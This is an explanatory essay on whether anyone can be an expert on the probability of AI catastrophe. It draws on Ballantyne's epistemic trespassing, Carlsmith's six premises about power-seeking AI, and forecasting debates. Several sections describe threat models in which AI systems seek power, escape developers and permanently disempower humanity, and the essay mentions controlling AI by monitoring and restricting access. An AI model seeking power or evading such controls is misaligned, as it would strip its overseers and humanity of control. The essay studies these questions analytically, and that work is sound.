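# Who can be an expert on questions that span many fields, such as the probability of AI catastrophe

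## What a composite question is, and the parts of the AI catastrophe question

A composite question is one whose answer depends on sub-questions from different fields. The probability of AI catastrophe is such a question. Writers on the subject usually use "AI catastrophe" to mean an outcome in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who work on AI often give their estimate as a single number, which they call p(doom). Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), explained p(doom) to general readers as a best guess and added that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

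People in many fields know something relevant to the probability of AI catastrophe. A machine-learning researcher knows how training shapes an AI system's behaviour, an economist knows what leads firms to release a product early, and a political scientist knows how often rival states manage to hold back a technology that all of them want. None of them knows all of this. People disagree about whether anyone could, partly because they disagree about what an expert is.

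### Experts and their fields

Expertise is relative to a field. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019) treats a field as a set of questions. The set can be very narrow, so a field need not match a university department. Fields can also overlap, as when biochemists and molecular biologists study some of the same questions with different tools. A person is an expert in a field at a given time if she has enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A layperson who trusts an expert may hold the same correct answers without meeting these conditions herself.

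An expert in this sense can be wrong. Newton held many mistaken views but was still an expert on the physics of his day. An expert also doesn't need a firm answer to every question in her field, because some questions are open and part of her competence is knowing which ones. The lack of a settled probability for AI catastrophe therefore does not, on its own, show that nobody is an expert on it. Ballantyne also separates expertise from reputation. When people call someone an expert on a whole profession or discipline, they are normally describing that person's social standing.

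Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, defined an expert in 2018 as someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems in a domain that they could not solve on their own, by passing on knowledge or skill. Croce quotes this definition in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*. Goldman added that to do this, the expert must have more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about the domain than most people do, and a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms.

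Both parts have drawn objections. Croce drops the clause about false beliefs because someone who never forms an opinion on a subject will have fewer false beliefs about it than a researcher who keeps proposing theories. A later essay, *Experts*, points out that an expert may be a hopeless teacher and that a good teacher need not be an expert. Croce proposes that an expert is someone who can advance the field by offering true answers to its disputed questions.

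The choice between these definitions affects who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe. Croce imagines Emma, a young woman in a closed community whose leader claims to heal the sick by spiritual power. After reading an introductory medical textbook, she can correct some of her neighbours' beliefs. Goldman's absolute minimum excludes her, but David Coady, a philosopher who rejects that minimum, would have to count her as an expert within her community. Someone who has read widely about AI risk has roughly the same advantage over most of the public as Emma has over her neighbours. If helping laypeople is enough, such a person may already be an expert on the whole question. If an expert must be able to advance the field, we first need to know which field that is.

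### Questions that several fields share

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when people address and answer it by combining evidence and techniques from two or more fields. This can happen in three ways:

- the evidence that a reliable answer requires comes from two or more fields;
- the skills for evaluating that evidence come from two or more fields;
- both the evidence and the skills do.

Ballantyne's example of a hybridized question is what caused the Cretaceous-Paleogene extinction, which ended the age of the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on it, and answering it takes a great deal of evidence and many skills from across their fields. A question can also become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers approached free will with conceptual analysis and thought experiments. Neuroscientists and psychologists then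 produced findings that seemed to bear on it, and the relevant evidence grew much more diverse. A question can be hybridized even when experts from only one field address it. Ballantyne worries that such experts pass judgment where they lack competence, which he calls epistemic trespassing.

Every composite question is hybridized, because its sub-questions draw on different fields. It is composite because it can also be divided into components, which people can state and estimate separately. In an argument, the components are the premises.

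### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the later work on AI catastrophe starts from the list of components in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He drew up the list for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that was then investigating the beliefs behind its own priorities. He later said the aim was to let a thoughtful reader who did not trust the organisation's staff follow its views on AI and either come to agree or point to the mistake.

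Carlsmith's report covers one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which AI systems seek power over people in ways that nobody intended and people lose control of them. It leaves out other routes, such as AI giving power to the wrong humans. The systems it covers outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and understand with reasonable accuracy how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His figures date from April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

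| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and financially feasible to build | 65% | 65.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52.0% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
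| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The middle column holds conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that A is true if B is true. The probability that both are true is the probability of B multiplied by the conditional probability of A given B. The same rule extends to six premises when each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises, so Carlsmith can multiply his numbers to get about 5%.

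The condition changes the numbers. Carlsmith puts premise 3 at 40%, assuming that strong incentives exist. In an appendix that regroups the argument into three premises, he gives the same claim 35% because he no longer assumes those incentives, and without them fewer dangerous systems would look attractive to deploy. The two figures imply about 15% for premise 3 if the incentives are weak (80% of 40%, plus 20% of 15%, makes 35%). Likewise, he gives premise 4 as much as 65% only because he already assumes that safe systems are hard to build and that unsafe ones are tempting to deploy. An economist who gives an unconditional opinion on one premise is therefore answering a different question from the one in the table.

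Carlsmith cautions against relying heavily on his estimate. Using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations on his mind. He warns that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and that adding premises tends to lower the product because people avoid assigning very high probabilities. He used a three-premise version to check for this bias. It also gives about 5%, but he had tried to make the versions agree and says the exercise does little to remove the bias. He also treats the 5% as a lower bound, because power-seeking systems could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

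He has since become more worried. In a May 2022 note in the same report, he puts the total above 10% but gives no new figures for the separate premises. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. That estimate has no end date and is not limited to the six premises, so it is not a straightforward update of the 5%. Superforecasters, whom researchers select for high measured accuracy on short-run questions, have given their own probabilities for the same premises.

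### The fields behind each premise

Carlsmith's reasons for his numbers show what kinds of knowledge each premise needs. His 65% for the first premise, which he does not argue for in the report, comes from his personal forecast of AI progress, which draws on his colleagues' investigations and on expert opinion. Machine-learning researchers and hardware engineers can speak to whether APS systems become possible. Economists can speak to whether they become financially feasible, which depends on costs and investment.

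Premise 2 mixes engineering with economics more closely, because judging it takes knowledge of both what engineers can build and what customers will pay for. Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many of the tasks that people want AI to do, but leaves a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems do the work instead. As he uses the word, there are "incentives" to make flammable tables if people want tables and nobody can make any other kind, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones.

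The third premise draws on several fields, though it sounds like the most technical of the six. Part of it is technical, since Carlsmith is concerned that current methods select systems that perform well on some measure of behaviour, while developers neither directly control nor understand the systems' objectives. Another part is theoretical. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with a wide variety of goals would tend to seek power. Thorstad, a philosopher, assesses this mathematics to judge a claim about machine learning, and argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the proofs fall short of what the case for AI catastrophe needs. The end of the premise, about systems that look attractive to deploy, concerns people's decisions. Carlsmith thinks that liability, regulation, public backlash and fear of personal harm will put some decision-makers off, and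 a lawyer or an economist is better placed to check that than a programmer.

Premise 4 is mainly a question about politics. The damage Carlsmith has in mind equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he expects smaller failures to come first as warnings. Much then depends on whether governments and firms respond to them, and he cites climate change as a reason for pessimism about international coordination. His later *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* works through an example with two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and holding back can be the better choice. Both countries racing and both waiting are then stable outcomes, a situation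 game theorists call a stag hunt. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith grants that real governments may hold false beliefs about the risk, and finding out what they believe takes knowledge of the particular governments, not game theory.

Premise 5 spans the most fields. Carlsmith lists ways a system might gain power, including hacking, money, computing capacity, control of automated factories, influence over public opinion, and biological or nuclear weapons. But he also notes that societies have sometimes turned away from technologies. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States, and scientists have not cloned humans, mainly for ethical reasons. A full assessment would need specialists in computer security, military strategy, biology, economics and the history of technology. Carlsmith says such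 scenarios are hard to analyse in any detail because they involve so many actors and feedback loops.

Only the last premise, that losing human control would be a catastrophe, lies mostly within one discipline, philosophy. Whether it is true depends on what makes a future valuable, whether intelligent agents would converge on good aims, and whether the AI systems that took over would be conscious. These questions belong to moral philosophy and the philosophy of mind, which may count as two fields under Ballantyne's narrow definition.

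So at least five of the six components are themselves hybridized questions. They can be split further. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts the argument as a set of related claims and examines the evidence for some of them, treating a system's awareness of its own situation as a separate precondition. Finer divisions like these give specialists questions closer to their own work, but they also require more conditional judgments across fields.

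Carlsmith's degree does not settle whether he had enough evidence and skill to estimate each premise. Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*, lists a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. The sixth premise is closest to that training, but it is the one he says he has not thought about very much. He estimated the others after years of full-time work on the subject, with comments from many colleagues, and he has described his team's questions as "cross-disciplinary, pre-paradigmatic, and conceptually gnarly".

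There are six main views about who, if anyone, is an expert on the whole question. The first is that nobody is, because nobody has the evidence and skills of every field involved. The second is that the experts are the specialists on the deciding part, the one whose answer would nearly settle the rest. The third is that combining fields is a skill of its own, which some writers think people learn in the young discipline of existential risk studies. Researchers who measure the accuracy of predictions tend to hold a fourth view, which favours general forecasters with a proven record. The fifth is that teams and institutions are the experts, because their members can know more together than any of them does alone. The sixth is that the question calls for practical wisdom, meaning sound judgment about what matters and what to do, which no single science teaches.

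## The view that no one is an expert on the whole question

The simplest case for this view starts from Ballantyne's definition of an expert. To judge reliably how likely an AI catastrophe is, one person would need enough evidence and skill in machine learning, economics, international politics, computer security, moral philosophy and probably several other fields, and nobody has all of that. A machine-learning researcher who gives a probability for the whole question may be an expert on part of it, but on the rest she is trespassing, in Ballantyne's sense.

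### Why trespassers should lower their confidence

Ballantyne's first example of a trespasser is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effect, he accused them of fraud and careless science. But Ballantyne is mainly interested in experts who know that a question extends beyond their field and answer it anyway.

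His principle covers an expert in one field who accepts a claim and recognises that she lacks another field's evidence about it, or the skills to evaluate that evidence. She then has reason to reduce her confidence in the claim, unless she has reason to accept a defence, meaning facts that show she breaks no norm of good judgment by accepting the claim.

An engineer who learns that political scientists have a large literature on arms control, which she has not read, has reason to be less confident in her belief about how likely AI catastrophe is. She has learned that her method left something out, though not whether catastrophe is more or less likely than she thought. Leaving something out is sometimes harmless. A mechanic who knows that a five-minute test for an engine fault is reliable can trust it without running a second test that takes hours. The engineer can't reason this way, because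 she already knows that the question needs evidence from several fields.

The principle concerns claims that a person accepts, so it needs some adapting to fit probabilities. An engineer who puts AI catastrophe at 20% can't follow it by cutting the figure to 10%, since the evidence she has neglected might support a higher one. She could instead give a wider range and be more willing to revise her estimate when someone from another field objects. Ballantyne leaves open how much people should reduce their confidence. He doesn't object to people merely investigating a question outside their field.

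### Three defences

A trespasser might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this defence for astrology but thinks it rarely works elsewhere, because outsiders are bad at recognising a worthless field. A programmer who dismisses political science research on whether rival states would slow AI development together would have to know it well enough to show that it is worthless, and by then she would no longer be trespassing. She might instead expect the research to support her view, but evidence on questions that several fields share is usually mixed.

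A specialist might also say that her own evidence settles the question. Ballantyne asks why the debate continues if it does. A specialist with a proof that nobody could control a superintelligent system could ignore much of the economics and politics. Thorstad assessed power-seeking theorems meant to provide part of such a proof, and he argues that they fall short.

Ballantyne expects one of trespassers' most common defences to be that their skills transfer to other fields. A physicist or philosopher may think that careful reasoning works the same way everywhere. Even if she is right, she still lacks the other field's evidence.

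### How far skills transfer

Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century. In a 1941 version of an experiment first run in 1908, boys fired a BB gun at a target under water. One group first heard how water bends light and makes the target appear out of place. When the experimenters changed the depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit the target than boys who had heard no explanation. Psychologists call this near transfer, because the new task was almost the same as the old one. Ballantyne reports that researchers are often pessimistic about far transfer, between tasks or subjects that differ greatly.

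He cites children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street but could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper. He also cites people who had solved a puzzle about medicine but failed to solve one with the same structure about warfare. In another study he cites, experimenters told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters of the students gave a number, because they applied a routine from arithmetic lessons where it made no sense.

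Ballantyne draws two reasons from this research to doubt a trespasser who claims her skills have transferred. First, the trespasser has no record of good judgment in the new field, and small changes of setting can make a skill that worked well before fail. Second, she lacks the background knowledge needed to use general advice. Advice to "consider both sides" is little use to someone who doesn't know the other side's best arguments.

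Most of these studies tested children or students on short puzzles, so they are weak evidence about researchers who spend years on a neighbouring subject. A study by the psychologist Samuel Wineburg is closer to the AI case. He asked high-school seniors and professional historians to work out what happened at the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary and conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but the other historians still did better than the students.

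Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, argues that expertise is brittle, meaning that it tends to fail outside a narrow range of conditions. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their performance on a simulator of keyhole surgery. Air-traffic controllers, who keep track of many aircraft at once, were no better than the general population at keeping track of shapes and colours. Experience sometimes even makes people worse, as when expert accountants adapted less well than novices to a new tax law that replaced a rule they knew, and when expert bridge players' performance fell more than novices' after experimenters changed the rules.

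Kilov uses this evidence to argue against the idea that philosophers have general thinking tools they can apply to any subject. The criticism is relevant to several people who have written about the whole question of AI catastrophe, including Carlsmith, because they trained as philosophers.

Kilov admits that some skills, such as reading, do generalise, and that the new bridge rules were arbitrary. Much of his evidence comes from games, sport and manual work, where people must respond quickly, whereas someone writing a report on AI risk can take months, look things up and ask colleagues. The accountants are a better comparison, but their case also raises doubts about specialists. Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems more capable than the ones today's researchers learned on. If experts struggle when their own field changes, a machine-learning researcher may have trouble even with the technical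 component.

### Two ways out

Ballantyne thinks most trespassers should do one of two things, the first of which is to gain expertise in the other field. The philosopher Alfred Mele did this when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. He learned enough of the science to judge what it meant for the philosophical debate. Ballantyne says few philosophers or scientists have followed Mele's example. Mele also had far fewer fields to learn than someone trying to master every part of the AI question.

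The alternative is to answer only questions within one's own field. An expert can do this by making conditional claims of the form "if another field shows that p, then q follows". An economist, for example, can say how quickly firms would adopt a system if engineers could build it at a given price, without judging whether engineers will be able to build it.

Filling in Carlsmith's table requires answers of this kind, since each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But his premises are too broad for each specialist to stay within her own field. Ballantyne sees the same difficulty with free will. A philosopher might address only the narrower question of whether free will is compatible with determinism, but experimental philosophers, who study people's intuitions about thought experiments, have evidence on that too. And once every specialist has given a conditional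 answer, someone still has to judge whether the answers fit together.

Adding a disclaimer does not make a claim conditional. Someone who says "I'm no political scientist, but I'd say 20%" is still judging the whole question. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) considers such disclaimers in court and concludes that a witness does not avoid trespassing merely by adding that she is not speaking as an expert.

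Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and he suggests that they work with colleagues from those fields. If a colleague tests an answer and finds it sound, the trespasser has more reason to believe it. But she then has to judge whether her colleague represents the field well, which is hard for an outsider.

### What separates one field from another

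The argument so far assumes that AI catastrophe spans several fields. If it were a field of its own, a person might become an expert on it without being an expert on each of those fields. Whether it is a separate field depends on how we tell fields apart.

Ballantyne lets any set of questions count as a field, so "How probable is AI catastrophe?" is already one. But an expert in that field must still have enough evidence and skill to answer the question reliably, and calling the question a field doesn't give anyone either. A machine-learning researcher who lacks them would no longer be trespassing on someone else's field, but she still wouldn't be an expert.

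The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans treat expertise as the property of a group. A newcomer becomes an expert by spending time with the group's members and picking up their tacit knowledge, which is what they know but can't fully put into words. The case for expertise on AI catastrophe is stronger by this standard, because people who work on AI safety form a community. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have described its "cohesive, interwoven social structures of knowledge-production and community-building". A newcomer can learn from its members which arguments they regard as settled and which objections they have heard many times.

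But a community can share a great deal of tacit knowledge and still be wrong about its subject, as astrologers are. In many sciences, experiments give outsiders some assurance that a group's methods work, but no experiment tests a probability of human extinction. Agreement inside the group also gives little assurance. According to *Experts*, agreement indicates truth only when people have reached their beliefs independently, and a guru's authority does not grow with the number of his followers. On this view, the AI safety community has experts on its own ideas and arguments, but that does not show that they can estimate the probability of catastrophe.

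A third way to mark off a field is by the problems that clients bring. This fits Goldman's view that experts help laypeople solve problems. It also fits Quast's *Expertise* (2016), which defines an expert as an authority who is competent enough to perform difficult services reliably and accurately, and who bears special responsibility for them. Quast quotes Zoltan Majdik and William Keith, who say that kinds of expertise "resonate with kinds of problems". AI catastrophe passes the first half of this test, because clients do bring the problem. Open Philanthropy wanted an answer when Carlsmith wrote his report, and governments want one now.

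Quast allows for clients who want something no one can provide, such as the Holy Grail or a way to turn mercury into gold by alchemy. An expert can still serve them well by persuading them to give up. Some critics of AI forecasts think policymakers who ask for the probability of extinction need similar advice.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction probabilities

Ballantyne's argument assumes that the evidence exists, spread over many fields. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that there is enough evidence anywhere. If they are right, learning more fields would not make anyone an expert on the probability of AI catastrophe. They object only to using such forecasts in public policy, not to academics making them or companies using them. They argue that a government must justify burdensome restrictions to people who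 reasonably disagree, so it needs a probability that someone can explain.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is induction from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. For AI catastrophe, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

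Another way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a trusted model, which works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level intelligence requires by assuming that it matches the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much shakier than the asteroid physics, and the estimate doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

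Forecasters are left with their own judgment, and they disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds after months of trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation that ordinary people engage in, with no special evidence or models behind it.

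Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show who is good at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know the true probabilities, but one never gives a figure below 1%, so their forecasts would differ on only about one question in a hundred, and only slightly. With the logarithmic score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million questions to give the better forecaster a 95% chance of coming out ahead. With the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

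These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small gap between them. If both answered the same questions, the total under the logarithmic score would be roughly a hundred thousand, with the other assumptions unchanged. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A test of that size would be difficult but possible, because nobody knows in advance which events are that rare. Even then, passing it would show skill on other kinds of rare events, and AI catastrophe might be too different for that skill to carry over.

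Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that most forecasters share. People also disagree about what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

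They do accept forecasts of more limited outcomes, such as how AI systems will perform on a test or affect the economy. They also say extinction estimates could become more reliable, though they don't expect this soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less cautious about policy. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this later. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can say that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that they set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a principle of political philosophy, and someone who thinks developers should have to show their products are safe would put the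 burden on the developers.

### Who decides what counts as trespassing

Critics of Ballantyne have mostly attacked the idea that trespassing is bad. Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who decides where a field's boundaries lie. Ballantyne lists the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. Smith replies that Dawkins has written mainly about religion for at least a decade, and that philosophers have no obvious claim to own a subject that clergy and sociologists could claim too.

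Smith says that, in practice, communities of people who recognise one another as experts decide who counts as an expert. Such a community can be treated as the authority on a subject without deserving to be, which he calls epistemic squatting. He accuses a school of American macroeconomists of this, because they cited one another's models for decades although the models bore little resemblance to reality. In the argument over AI catastrophe, each side can accuse the other of the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers not to defer to the AI safety community's views on its own subject, while people in that community can reply that their critics haven't read the relevant work.

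Smith also thinks outsiders do good. Zeynep Tufekci, a journalist, argued for masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic against the advice of official health bodies, which later accepted that she was right. In a study he cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable, and each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' gear than for its own. But the study measured novelty, and novel ideas can be wrong. Ballantyne could accept the result, since he doesn't object to outsiders investigating and making suggestions. Smith's examples of successful outsiders are people whom events later proved right, and he admits that the pandemic also produced many cranks. Events have not yet shown which outsiders are right about AI catastrophe.

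*Friend or Foe?* (2024) goes further and presents trespassing as essential to scientific progress. It credits trespassers with some significant discoveries and warns that a wholly negative view would call into question the methods of interdisciplinary fields, which depend on experts from several disciplines. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a middle position. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that skills and evidence are not enough to justify trespassing. Trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously. On this view, an AI researcher may give a probability for the whole question if she knows what economists and political scientists disagree about and lets it affect her answer.

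DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that trespassers do wrong by abusing their authority as experts and neglecting how vulnerable novices are to it. He wants an explanation that depends on their being experts and also covers those who don't realise they are trespassing. On this account, a famous computer scientist who announces a p(doom) on television may do wrong even if he sincerely thinks himself qualified, because viewers can't tell which part of the number rests on his expertise. A person with no reputation who posts the same number online has no such authority to abuse. The first problem remains even if we accept this account, because a scientist can be scrupulous about what she tells the public and still lack the evidence to estimate the overall probability.

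### Deciding without an expert

Even if nobody is an expert on the whole question, governments still have to decide what to do about AI. Leaving it unregulated is also a choice, and it is sensible only if the risk is low enough or regulation would not reduce it. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends assigning probabilities to events like AI catastrophe against Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, and argues that these probabilities can be useful for policy. She discloses at the start that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

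Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected that uncertainty cuts both ways asked them to add that the policies should also help if the risk is high. With that addition, the advice covers measures that are cheap or useful for other reasons, but not expensive ones that are worth their cost only if the risk is substantial.

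A decision-maker sometimes needs to know only whether a probability is above or below the level at which a measure becomes worthwhile. Suppose a measure is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above 0.1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, so both would support the measure. If the level is 1%, only the AI expert would support it, and the decision-maker has to choose whose judgment to rely on, although neither is an expert on the whole question.

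## The view that specialists on the deciding part are the experts

Some writers think the question only appears to need many fields. If knowing the answer to one part of it would be enough to know that AI catastrophe was either nearly certain or nearly impossible, the specialists who study that part would be the experts.

Let C stand for the component. The probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)

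If catastrophe has a probability of 95% when C is true and 2% when C is false, its overall probability is always within five percentage points of the probability of C. A specialist who puts C at 50% can therefore put catastrophe at about 49% without studying anything else. If the two figures are 60% and 30%, C still matters, but a specialist who found out for certain that C was true would know only that the risk was 60%.

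No premise in Carlsmith's table both settles the question and belongs to one field. If his first three premises were true, his remaining estimates would imply about a 25% probability of catastrophe. If the third were false, the route he describes would not exist. Specialists on the third premise could therefore rule that route out, but they couldn't show that it ends in catastrophe. The fifth premise comes much closer to settling the question, because Carlsmith gives catastrophe a 95% probability once it is true. But that premise is that AI systems have already permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, and it spans more fields than any other.

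People who think there is a deciding component disagree about which one it is.

### Alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, decides how likely an AI catastrophe is. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and Soares is its president. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the major AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed.

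Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how this would happen, but they think an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their comparison with a melting ice cube. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, though nobody can calculate the path of each molecule. They say that successful forecasters look for the parts of the future that are "easy calls" from the right angle. If they are right, we can predict the outcome without knowing which weapons or political mistakes would be involved, and most of the specialists relevant to Carlsmith's fifth premise have little to add.

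Physicists are sure the ice cube will melt because they have a tested theory of heat and people have watched a lot of ice melt, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Quirk thinks the comparison suggests the certainty of a natural law, which he guesses is more than even Yudkowsky and Soares have. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book doesn't contain the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The three have a stake in the answer, since their critics say their work on AI will destroy the world.

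Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional, so even if they are right, estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires estimating whether anyone will build such a system, which depends on investment and politics as well as engineering. Whether people solve alignment also depends on how hard they try. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky predicted that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". An alignment researcher can speak to the difficulty of the problem, but how hard companies and governments will try to solve it is not a technical matter.

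Solving alignment might not bring the risk close to zero either. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list other dangers of very rapid progress, including new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI to stay in power. They consider which of these problems people could leave to an aligned superintelligence, and discuss problems that may arise, and opportunities that may close, before one exists. A dictator could also use a perfectly aligned system to hold power permanently, which would be a catastrophe under the usual definition.

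### The limits of current architectures

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, thinks the basic network design behind today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. According to R&D World, he holds that AI systems are still far from human-level intelligence or common-sense reasoning. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, quotes him calling the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

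If LeCun is right about language models, AI catastrophe is less likely in the next few years. But his argument doesn't rule out catastrophe from another architecture, and he works on alternatives himself. A researcher can understand why language models fall short without knowing when someone will invent a replacement or whether people could control it. LeCun's claim is therefore a reason to expect the danger later, but isn't enough on its own to dismiss it as ridiculous.

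LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both take the threat seriously. Hinton puts the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). One of his reasons is that, because AI systems are digital, thousands of copies of the same network can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned, which people can't do.

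Even if the deciding part lay entirely within machine learning, a layperson would have to choose between specialists who won the same prize for the same body of work. This doesn't refute the view, since Ballantyne allows that experts may face open questions in their own field. But finding the right field would not be enough to give anyone a probability.

### Diffusion and control

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates AI methods from the applications that companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications. Each proceeds at its own speed, and they expect the effects on the economy and society to take decades. They see how people use AI systems, rather than how capable the systems become, as the deciding part.

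In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm in not replacing it. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because laws, habits and organisations limit what AI can do, and an AI system can't remove those limits by improving its own design.

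Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can control AI systems without aligning them, because companies can monitor a system and restrict its access whatever its aims are. They say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also say that a reader can accept their argument about diffusion without accepting the one about control. The view that specialists on the deciding part are the experts needs a single deciding part, but this leaves two, diffusion and control. Control bears more directly on catastrophe, because slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not protect anyone from a dangerous system that had already escaped from its developer.

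Critics doubt that diffusion will stay slow. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, superintelligence arrives within a few years. dkalish notes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the United States and China in this scenario recognize the economic and political importance of superintelligence and set up special economic zones free of some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. According to the LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology*, gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is like past technologies.

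### The automation of AI research

AI may spread fastest inside AI companies, and a well-known version of this view treats AI research as the deciding part. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research". He expected automated researchers to produce superintelligence, which would then solve robotics and transform other sciences within years. If he is right, the experts are the people who know how AI research works.

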